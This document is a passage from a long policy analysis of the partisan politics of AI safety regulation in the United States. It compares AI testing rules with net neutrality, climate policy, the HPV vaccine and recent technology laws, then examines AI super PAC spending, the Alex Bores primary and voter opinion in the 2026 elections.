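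Net neutrality was new to many Americans in 2014 and 2015. *Seize Your Moment, My Lovely Trolls* (Brewer, Young and colleagues, 2018) cites polls in which 46% of Americans had heard the term in November 2014 and 52% had in February 2015. The researchers also classified television stories from those two years. On Fox News, which has a conservative audience, 35% of the 20 stories were mainly against net neutrality and 10% were mainly for it. On MSNBC, which has a liberal audience, half of the 18 stories were mainly for it and none were mainly against it. With so few stories, most viewers probably heard little about the issue from either channel.

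Voters never became as divided as the FCC, at least when pollsters explained the policy first. The Program for Public Consultation, which later polled people on AI testing, gave registered voters a short briefing and arguments from both sides.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against repealing net neutrality, December 2017 | 89% | 75% | 14 |
| Against the repeal, 2018 | 90% | 82% | 8 |
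| For restoring net neutrality, early 2022 | 82% | 65% | 17 |

The first poll, *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* (2017), came out two days before the FCC voted to repeal the net neutrality rule. Although 59% of Republicans found the case for repeal convincing, three-quarters opposed it in the end. *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* found that Republican opposition was even higher after the party's own appointees had repealed the rule. Support for net neutrality was lower in the 2022 poll, *Three-in-Four Voters Favor Reinstating Net Neutrality in Public Consultation Survey*. The pollsters suggest that people tend to favour whatever rules are in force, and by 2022 there was no federal net neutrality rule.

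The briefing may have made these Republicans more favourable than they would be during a campaign. In *Preempting polarization*, the experiment on the order of information, Republicans who saw factual arguments before the parties' positions gave 21.6% of a 50-cent bonus to a charity that campaigns for net neutrality, while those who saw the party positions first gave 14.7%. Republicans were also 16 points more likely to find an argument for the rule convincing when they didn't yet know their party opposed it. The order did not clearly affect the donations of 841 Democrats. A few cents is a very small stake, but the difference in support for net neutrality among Republicans was still there several weeks later.

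Public support did little to protect net neutrality. The FCC adopted a strong rule in 2015, repealed it in 2017 and restored it in 2024, each time in a 3-2 party-line vote. A federal court paused the restored rule and then unanimously struck it down on 2 January 2025. The judges held that broadband is an "information service" under the law, so the FCC had no authority to impose the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Earlier courts had deferred to the agency's reading of the law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

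Congress could have settled the dispute over net neutrality with a new law. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in May 2018 to reverse the repeal, and the three Republicans in favour included John Kennedy, who later proposed the AI kill switch. House Republican leaders never held a vote on it. After the court's decision, the FCC's Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, again asked Congress to legislate, while her Republican successor, Brendan Carr, welcomed the end of what he called President Biden's "Internet power grab", according to NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC’s Title II Order*.

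State net neutrality laws remain in force despite the Sixth Circuit's decision against the federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. Some also had Republican support. New America's *Net Neutrality Has Always Been a Bipartisan Issue* reports that ten Republican legislators in Oregon voted for that state's law, and that Vermont's Republican governor required internet providers with state contracts to follow net neutrality.

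Net neutrality is a close match for AI testing. Both are technical rules that few voters know in detail but most support. In both cases, a Democratic president acted through the executive branch, his successor reversed the policy, and some states passed their own laws. The industries were also divided. Cable companies wanted the net neutrality repeal, while many technology companies, including Netflix, opposed it, according to Fortune (2017). This division didn't keep net neutrality bipartisan, perhaps because each party's position had rich companies behind it.

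The comparison is weaker on the size of the harm, because AI could do much more damage than the repeal of net neutrality. A slower video is a nuisance, and few people could tell whether their provider was responsible. In the 2022 poll, half of respondents found convincing the argument that worries about the repeal had been overblown. An AI system that attacked a hospital would be much harder to overlook, so politicians could face more pressure to act on AI than they did on net neutrality.

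### Climate policy

Climate change shows how far voters can move apart. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) found that Americans had become more divided by party on the environment than on any other political topic in Gallup's surveys, including health care and illegal immigration. Green Queen's *In Trump’s America, Only 14% of Republicans Call Climate Change A Threat* reported that by 2025 only 14% of Republicans saw climate change as a threat to them, while 63% of all Americans thought its effects had already begun.

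Some Republican leaders supported action on climate change. George H. W. Bush promised to act on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and John McCain supported a cap on emissions as the party's candidate in 2008. But the most prominent advocates were Democrats. Bill Clinton campaigned for an international climate agreement in the autumn of 1997. A survey by Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that the parties' supporters moved apart on the issue over the following months, mainly because strong Democrats became more convinced of the problem.

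In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) provide the broadest evidence on whom voters were reacting to. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annual from 1986, and compared these with computer-coded news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with messages from party politicians, especially Democrats. They also ran an experiment with 3,000 people to test whether such messages could cause the change. They concluded that Republicans had reacted against Democratic politicians, much as the other party's support put people off the British trade agreement.

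USC's *How the oil industry and growing political divides turned climate change into a partisan issue* instead puts much of the blame on the oil industry. The two accounts can both be true. If industry pressure persuades Republican politicians not to support climate policy, nearly all the politicians who call for it on the news will be Democrats. Republican viewers could then be reacting to Democrats as a result of that pressure. News coverage alone can't show how much the industry influenced Republican politicians.

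Guber found that Democrats and Republicans were divided on global warming only among people who said they understood the issue. She attributes this to their learning where the parties stand, but people who follow politics also tend to have stronger party loyalties to begin with, which could also explain the divide. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) offers some evidence that politicians influence these views. Among conservatives, following the news was associated with more doubt about climate change but not about evolution. If attentive conservatives simply distrusted scientists more, they should have been more sceptical about both.

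If Guber's result applies to AI, the present gap between the parties' voters may be modest partly because most people don't yet know what their party thinks. The gap would then grow as they learned more, even if no one changed the policy.

*Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (2025) uses Donald Trump's presidency to test whether Republicans follow a leader who questions global warming. Using a survey that followed the same people over time, *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* found that belief in climate change fell immediately after he won in November 2016, while positive feelings towards the Republican Party rose. The timing fits the idea that Republicans followed Trump, but the fall in belief was general and the election changed many things at once, so the fall can't be put down entirely to what he had said about the climate. His arrival also can't explain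 a gap that had been growing for more than a decade.

In Congress, competition with other countries hurt climate policy before the parties had fully divided over it. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that exempted developing countries, including China, from binding limits. Clinton never submitted the Kyoto agreement to the Senate for approval. In 2009 the House passed a cap on emissions by 219 to 212, with only eight Republicans in favour, and the Senate never voted on it.

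Presidents then relied on regulation. Trump repealed Obama's main rule on power plants, and the United States left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it under Biden and left again. In 2022 Democrats passed large clean-energy subsidies without any Republican votes. Republicans cut back many of these subsidies in 2025, although the money had gone to factories and power projects in many Republican districts.

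AI resembles climate change in one important way, since experts on both warn of large harms that most people haven't experienced. The two are otherwise fairly different. A serious climate policy changes fuel prices and threatens jobs in particular regions, while a testing law for a handful of AI companies would hardly affect most household budgets. The partisan gap on climate also took decades to grow. It is better evidence of how voters follow politicians than of how large the gap on AI will become.

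### The HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is a common sexually transmitted infection that can cause cervical and other cancers. In June 2006 the Food and Drug Administration approved the first vaccine against it, Gardasil, for girls and young women. Its manufacturer, Merck, then lobbied states to require it for school, and in 2007 legislators in about half the states introduced bills to do so.

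Requiring the HPV vaccine divided Republicans. Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered in February 2007 that girls entering sixth grade get the vaccine, and the Republican legislature overturned his order by large majorities. Opponents included religious conservatives, who worried about encouraging sex, and parents who objected to a mandate for such a new product or to Merck's influence. Virginia's Republican legislature passed a requirement the same year, but let parents opt out easily. The issue still divided the party in 2011, when Michele Bachmann attacked Perry over it in the race for the presidential nomination.

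Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, blamed the conflict over Gardasil, the HPV vaccine, on how it was introduced. In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), he compared it with the vaccine against hepatitis B, which can also spread through sex. Most states required the hepatitis B vaccine without much conflict, and over 90% of children received it. Parents had usually heard about that vaccine from their child's doctor, but they first heard about Gardasil from news reports of a political fight. Kahan thought Merck had provoked the fight by rushing to get a girls-only vaccine approved and then made compulsory.

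In an earlier experiment that supports part of this, Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,500 Americans arguments for and against requiring the HPV vaccine. People with different cultural values disagreed more when the experts making the arguments took the side their apparent values would suggest, and less when the experts took the opposite side. In a 2010 experiment, Sarah Gollust and colleagues found that reading about the controversy reduced support for requiring the vaccine.

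Neither experiment shows that the controversy kept many girls from getting the vaccine. The comparison with hepatitis B has a serious weakness, because babies get that vaccine during routine doctor visits, while the HPV vaccine is for 11- and 12-year-olds, who go less often and originally needed three doses. Evidence from other countries also suggests that delivery matters a lot. Australia and Britain offered the vaccine in schools and soon reached most girls, while France relied on doctors and had very low coverage for years, even though it had no American-style fight over mandates.

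HPV vaccination in the United States rose steadily despite the dispute. In the government's annual survey of teenagers, the share of girls with at least one dose rose from 25% in 2007 to 57% in 2013. Over the same period, the share of teenagers who had received a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, given at about the same age, rose from 30% to 86%. But many more states required the booster for school. By the early 2020s, only Hawaii, Rhode Island, Virginia and the District of Columbia required the HPV vaccine. The controversy may therefore have limited vaccination mainly by stopping mandates, rather than by turning parents against the vaccine.

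The HPV vaccine is a poor match for AI testing in most respects, since a vaccine mandate applies to people's own children and a testing law would apply to a few companies. But in both cases, it is risky to demand a legal requirement before people have heard of the policy from anyone they trust. Merck's role is also relevant, because critics accuse AI companies that support regulation of wanting to profit from it.

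### Technology laws that stayed bipartisan

Congress also passed technology policies with large majorities from both parties while it was failing to agree on AI safety.

| Measure | Vote | Main target | Industry's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, 2024 | House 352–65; Senate 79–18, as part of a foreign aid package | Chinese control of a popular app | It singled out one foreign-owned company | Became law, but Trump delayed enforcement |
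| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Senate 91–3 | Harm to children on social media | Divided | The House never voted on it |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Senate unanimous; House 409–2 | Intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes | Several large platforms in favour | Became law |

The TikTok law required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House committee on competition with China sponsored the bill. Trump, who was about to become the Republican candidate for president, came out against it shortly before the House vote, but 197 Republicans voted for it and only 15 against. Fear of China evidently mattered more to most of them than Trump's wishes.

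Voters were less enthusiastic than Congress about banning TikTok. In Pew's polls, support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. Net neutrality, by contrast, had the support of large public majorities but few Republicans in Congress. Agreement among voters is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement among politicians.

The Take It Down Act was meant to protect victims whom anyone could identify with. Teenage girls told Congress how classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, which showed Republicans that the president's own family supported it. The law's main requirement is also simple. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Free-speech groups warned that people could abuse the procedure to remove lawful material, but that objection wasn't partisan.

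The AI proposals and the online safety bills had similar bipartisan sponsors, so the subject and the opposition probably explain more of the difference than sponsorship does. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Take It Down Act through the Senate but failed to agree on an AI safety bill in 2026. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley want compulsory tests of AI models, and Blumenthal had also sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act with the Republican Marsha Blackburn.

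Industry opposition may explain why the children's bill stalled in the House despite support from nearly the whole Senate. Microsoft and Snap supported it, but a trade group whose members include Meta and Google fought it. Some House Republicans also feared that it would lead to censorship, and some groups on the left worried that officials would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. House leaders may have had no strong reason to hold a vote.

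Passing a law doesn't guarantee that it will be enforced. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that instruction while he looked for a buyer. An AI testing law would depend on the executive branch even more, because officials would have to run or supervise the tests.

These laws are better precedents for some AI safety measures than for others. A rule to stop China from stealing advanced models would target a foreign adversary, as the TikTok law did. Supporters of a rule on AI companions for children can point to the kind of victim who helped the Take It Down Act pass. Supporters of testing for accidents that haven't happened can point to neither an adversary nor such a victim, although since the attack on Hugging Face they can name at least one victim.

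### Why famous cases exaggerate the danger

Net neutrality, climate change and the HPV vaccine are familiar examples because they became political fights. People rarely write about technical standards that both parties supported. The familiar cases can show how a policy becomes partisan, but not how often that happens.

Suppose 40 technology policies start with majority support in both parties and 6 later become partisan. The risk of becoming partisan is then 15%, but someone who studied only three of those six would find a rate of 100%.

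The same mistake can make a cause look more powerful than it is. Suppose that presidents publicly endorsed 20 of the 40 policies, including 5 of the 6 that became partisan. Endorsed policies would then be five times as likely to become partisan as the others (5 of 20, or 25%, compared with 1 of 20, or 5%). Three-quarters of them would still stay bipartisan, so a president who wanted one of these policies might reasonably accept the risk. Someone who looked only at the 6 partisan policies could wrongly conclude that an endorsement almost always makes a policy partisan.

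Looking only at laws that passed easily creates the opposite bias. The TikTok law and the Take It Down Act make a foreign adversary or a sympathetic victim look more effective than it usually is, because many bills about China or children never get a vote. A fairer test would list every technology bill that had sponsors from both parties in a given year, then record which became partisan, which became law and which stalled. Such a list would include AI safety bills that passed and others that stalled. Illinois passed its law on frontier models with no votes against it in the state House, while the testing bill in Congress never reached the floor.

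## What do politicians pay at elections for their position on AI?

Supporting AI rules appears to have lost politicians few votes in 2026, but it could bring millions of dollars in attack adverts. Opposing the rules seems to have been riskier with voters. These effects are hard to measure because few people voted mainly on AI and a national swing to the Democrats decided many of the races in which AI groups spent money.

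### An experiment on candidates' positions

The most direct test is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a family policy think tank. Toscano and Stone surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans, with large samples in Michigan and five strongly Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah.

Each respondent assessed one candidate for Congress, whose party and position were chosen at random. The candidate wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, to limit state regulation of AI, or to speed up permits for the power plants that AI data centres need. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Each position's score is the percentage who said "more" minus the percentage who said "less".

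| Candidate's position | Democratic-leaning voters | Republican-leaning voters |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm to children | Helps | Helps |
| Limits on state AI rules | Hurts | About neutral nationally, but hurts Republican candidates in strongly Republican states |
| Faster permits for power plants | Hurts | Mixed, with at most a slight penalty in strongly Republican states |

A Republican candidate who backed preemption lost support among both Trump and Harris voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024. Backing preemption did not reduce the candidate's support in the other states, and in the most Democratic of them, Republican voters preferred a Republican who backed it.

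The difference between states may be partly chance. Toscano and Stone sorted the states into three groups only after noticing that Republicans in their six chosen states disliked preemption more than Republicans elsewhere. Splitting the sample by position, candidate's party, voter's side and type of state gives 36 groups averaging about 170 people, and a score from a group that size could easily be off by 12 points. Michigan also doesn't fit the pattern, because it belongs to the middle group of states, where Republican candidates supposedly lost no support, but its Republican voters were among the most hostile to preemption.

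Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people's reports of how they would vote are also a poor guide to how many would switch. A Harris voter who becomes "less likely" to support a Republican was probably never going to vote for one. If, in an invented example, 20% of a Republican's own voters said that preemption made them less likely to support him, and one in ten of those switched, he would lose 2% of his voters. That would hardly matter in a safe seat in November but could decide a close primary.

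The Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption. Toscano and Stone say they worded the survey questions as neutrally as they could, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. But the questions describe the candidate only as supporting laws that limit state AI regulation. Supporters of preemption would add that a national standard would replace the state laws, and voters who heard that might react less badly.

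Liability for harm to children is also very different from testing frontier models. Elsewhere in the survey, 69% of voters wanted major penalties for a company if its AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 70% if the system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 70% if the system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. A candidate who supported liability for catastrophes might therefore do about as well as one who talked about children, but the experiment didn't test this.

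### Two networks of donors

A politician's position on AI can also attract election spending. In 2026, most of this money came from *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with the candidates they support.

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Its main donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It wants a single national framework in place of differing state laws. Its stated mission includes opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). It spends through one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

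Public First set up a rival network a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, run it. Public First Action, the network's non-profit, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. However, a gift for other work can free up other donors' money for adverts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the super PACs.

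The side that supported AI rules had at least as much money as the side that opposed them. The first two rows of the table come from CNBC's analysis of Federal Election Commission filings up to 20 October, as summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The last two come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied on Public First's own figure for its spending.

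| | Leading the Future | Groups supporting AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on primaries for Congress | About $26 million | $32.1 million |
| Spent on general elections for Congress | About $8 million | $6.9 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (Public First only) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 (Public First only) |

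The totals in the third row are higher partly because they cover a longer period. Leading the Future also spent on at least one state race.

Both networks put most of their money into primaries, where fewer people vote and many know little about the candidates. In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 on adverts for Aaron Flint in a Republican House primary. His opponent, Al Olszewski, lost by 30 points and told the Los Angeles Times, in *'I got crushed'* (2026), that a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that kind of money. But Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Trump had also endorsed Flint, so the adverts weren't Olszewski's only disadvantage.

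The adverts mostly avoided AI. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted Trump's praise of her, and one for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies. According to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*, AI groups often told Democratic voters that the candidate would stand up to Trump, and told Republican voters that Trump had endorsed the candidate.

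This suggests that the consultants who wrote the adverts didn't expect a candidate's position on AI to win many votes. It also makes the results hard to interpret, because a defeat after months of adverts about something else is evidence of the effect of campaign spending rather than of voters' views on AI testing. A politician can therefore lose votes because of a position on AI even if most voters share it or have never heard of it.

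### Alex Bores's race

The clearest attempt to punish a politician for supporting AI rules was the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan. His platform included independent testing of frontier models and a possible kill switch.

Leading the Future said in November 2025 that it would oppose Bores. In December, Think Big spent $118,350 on its first adverts, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. By the primary on 23 June it had spent more than $8 million. The adverts attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is a donor to Leading the Future.

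In response to the attack, super PACs that support AI safety spent more than $19 million backing Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Most of it came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, funded another $3.3 million, and a group backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism spent $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

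Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Lasher was always the favourite, so the result can't simply be credited to Leading the Future. He had worked for the district's retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Bores's chances improved during the campaign. When Leading the Future entered the race, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, the figures were 31% and 68%. Some of that rise came as weaker candidates lost support, but Bores also gained on Lasher. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, and every poll in May put the gap at four points or less. Leading the Future's attack may have helped him by making him nationally known,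 and so may his allies' money, much of which arrived late. Nobody can separate the two effects, because the attack is part of the reason the money came.

Bores's position on AI drew more than twice as much outside money for him as against him. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that he still warned the campaign against him would discourage other legislators from regulating AI. His worry is reasonable, because a little-known state legislator who sponsors a similar bill can't count on $19 million in support.

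The result did little to advance the AI industry's agenda. Lasher told supporters that he wouldn't take direction from AI companies on either side, and he supported a national moratorium on building data centres. Fortune (2026) reported that he pledged to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. If Leading the Future wanted one fewer supporter of AI rules in Congress, it failed, but it may have made other politicians more hesitant to lead on the issue.

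The attack also cost the group donations. After the race, Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million when OpenAI employees objected. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### Which candidates won in November

A group can get a high win rate by backing people who were going to win anyway, so Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 does not necessarily mean it was more effective than Public First, which had 10 wins from 17.

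Suppose, as an invented example, that one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 40% chance. Without changing a single vote, it should expect

40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.40 = 42 wins out of 48.

Now suppose that another group backs 5 candidates with a 97% chance and 12 with a 45% chance. It should expect

5 × 0.97 + 12 × 0.45 = 10.25 wins out of 17.

These are almost exactly the two networks' records, although neither group in the example has had any effect.

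Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but most of its wins came in races where its candidate was the favourite. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), it won all 74 of those races and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

Leading the Future did badly in close races. The candidate it backed most heavily was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. She lost even though American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Flint also lost in a Montana district that Republicans had held, and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina.

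Two of the winning candidates backed by Public First had sponsored major state AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's, and Manny Rutinel worked on Colorado's and made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. A national reputation for regulating AI evidently didn't stop either of them from reaching Congress. But Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

Florida's 25th district illustrates how little AI positions mattered compared with party. Leading the Future had spent $310,000 in the primary supporting Jared Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent. A super PAC that favors stricter AI rules had spent about $857,000 supporting his Republican opponent, Scott Singer, and another $740,000 opposing one of Singer's primary rivals. Moskowitz, the industry's choice, won, while the industry's candidate in South Carolina lost to a Democrat. The Democratic swing explains both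 results more simply than AI spending does.

Both networks seem to have doubted that they could help much in November. Sledge found that, a week before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought this was because the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Another explanation is that a few million dollars has more effect in a primary than in a general election, where the parties and other donors spend far more.

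Donors can't rely on the winners they backed to support their policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

### Did AI change people's votes?

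Exit polls offer some evidence that AI hurt Republicans. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. These add up to the 56% that other reports describe as concern about AI and data centres together. In the same poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. But the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher than data centres as factors in their vote.

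Many people who disliked data centres didn't change their vote because of them. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Data centres were a low-salience issue for these voters, and testing frontier models is probably even less salient because few voters see any sign of it.

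Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by survey researchers, comes closest to a study of the effect on votes. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August, and 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Of those opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

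That association may exist because people who disliked data centres chose Democrats, or because Democratic candidates' campaigns turned people against data centres. The survey also measured voting intentions in August rather than votes in November. A more convincing study would check whether Republicans lost more support in districts with a planned data centre than in similar districts without one.

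Opposition to data centres is an uncertain guide to voters' views on AI safety policy. When researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. Voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can vote against a data centre because of noise without having any view on audits of AI models.

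Two Texas Republicans changed their positions on AI late and still lost. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make Texas the centre of AI development, but then said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, told voters the pause existed "in name only", and she won. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his mind and lost his race for the Senate. Both may have lost for other reasons, and they might have done worse if they had kept their old positions.

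Some Republican professionals think the party's message on AI failed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said "beat China" didn't resonate where it needed to. Her view fits the polls in which most voters chose safety over speed. But she was explaining a bad defeat, and after one, any part of the campaign can look like a mistake.

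The election is better evidence that supporting AI rules was politically safe than that it won votes. Several well-known supporters won, and in the most prominent defeat, Bores lost to a candidate with a similar AI agenda. Republicans close to the AI industry did badly, but so did other Republicans.

### Pressure inside the parties

A legislator may have good reasons to avoid AI safety bills even if most voters like them. Donors and party leaders can single out one legislator, while each legislator who votes for a popular bill gets only a small share of voters' approval.

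The threat from donors works best when few legislators lead on an issue. Suppose an industry group can afford to attack four legislators, and each attack lowers the target's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. If 80 legislators sponsor an AI testing bill, each has a 5% chance of being a target, so sponsoring it lowers their chance of re-election by an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. If only five sponsor it, each has an 80% chance of being a target, and the average loss is 8 points. The first few sponsors therefore take most of the risk, even if sponsoring the bill would be safe once it had wide support.

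Leading the Future's entire election spending would have paid for only about six attacks like the one on Bores, at $8 million each. Manhattan is an expensive place to campaign, though, and a much smaller sum bought a lot of adverts in the Montana primary. By June, Bores was still the only candidate the group had opposed directly. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of technology companies, thinks Leading the Future aimed to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking risks on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

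Leading the Future took its approach from Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of cryptocurrency. He lost, and politicians in both parties noticed. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he beat Jon Husted. White argues that much of these super PACs' influence comes from legislators' fear of them, which Brown's victory should reduce. The threat from AI donors looks weaker for the same reason, although Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028.

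Donors who want to block a law also have an easier task than those who want to pass one. A federal bill usually needs 60 Senate votes, so frightening a handful of senators can be enough to block it. The most worried members can help stall the bill without publicly voting against it, by declining to sponsor it, asking for more hearings, or telling their leaders they would rather not have a vote.

Republicans probably worry more about a primary challenger endorsed by Trump than about AI donors. Legislators who fear Trump will tend to avoid a fight with him, so there may be few public examples of him punishing anyone over AI even if the fear is widespread. Bores's race provides no evidence about this fear, since he was a Democrat running against other Democrats.

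Trump's allies also expect loyalty from the industry. *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News it was "a slap in the face" when Leading the Future hired Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. The group's position on AI was close to the president's, but it planned to support some Democrats as well. A company that funds such a campaign can therefore lose favour at the White House even when the two agree on AI.

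A Republican can work on AI safety without openly opposing Trump or losing his approval. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican whose advert quoted his praise, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, and Public First supported her. Her bill is fairly narrow and concerns national security, so it would be easier for Trump to tolerate than a general testing law. She is also only one example.

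A Republican in a strongly Republican state may have to choose between Trump and the voters on preemption. Toscano and Stone found the most opposition to preemption in the states where a primary challenge is most dangerous. Trump wants preemption, so legislators who oppose it risk angering him, while those who support it give a challenger an issue to use against them. The Senate's 99-to-1 vote in 2025 let Republicans avoid that choice, because no one could single out a senator who had voted with nearly all the others.

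## Can the political cost be lowered, and is it always worth lowering?

Few AI safety bills can win the nearly unanimous vote that would protect legislators from criticism, so the bills' supporters need other ways to lower the political cost. They can look for sponsors in both parties, choose different messengers and arguments, narrow the bill, or avoid Congress. Supporters give something up with each of these methods, and sometimes it is better to accept a party label along with the votes it brings.

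### Sponsors from both parties

A Republican co-sponsor gives other Republicans a reason to think a bill isn't a Democratic project, and an answer to primary challengers who claim it is. In the experiments on Covid plans, joint sponsorship broadened support among voters. In Illinois, the Republican leaders of both chambers co-sponsored SB 315, and most of their members voted for it.

The sponsor's standing in the party probably matters a lot. Josh Hawley is one of the AI industry's harshest critics in Congress, so his sponsorship of the testing bill is weak evidence that Republican leaders would accept it. A committee chair or party leader would be a more useful sponsor but would also ask for more in return.

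Some AI safety advocates think their movement should endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. This would protect the movement's reputation, but it would also let either party block its agenda by refusing to sponsor bills. Bipartisan sponsorship also doesn't guarantee a vote. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, sponsored a bill together and didn't get one.

### Messengers whom sceptics trust

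Republicans who distrust the people who usually talk about AI safety might listen to a pastor, a retired general or a parent instead, but the evidence on clergy is disappointing. *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes* (Sarkar and Coppock, 2026) reanalysed the original data from 43 experiments. Endorsements by religious leaders moved people's views on a policy by an average of 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1 point, so the true average could easily be zero. Religious people responded no more than others did.

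Religious messages also had an average effect of 1 point compared with no message, but individual estimates ranged from −14 to +31 points. A pastor may persuade people in some places, though nobody can yet predict where. Clergy could also have influence in ways these experiments don't measure, such as by asking a senator for a meeting.

Researchers have also tried using conservatives to persuade other conservatives about the environment. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) cites some studies suggesting that this works and two that found no benefit. Military officers and parents may do better on AI, since they can speak from experience about weapons or children, but this is a guess. Trump would probably be the strongest messenger for Republicans but lose some support among Democrats.

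### Moral reframing

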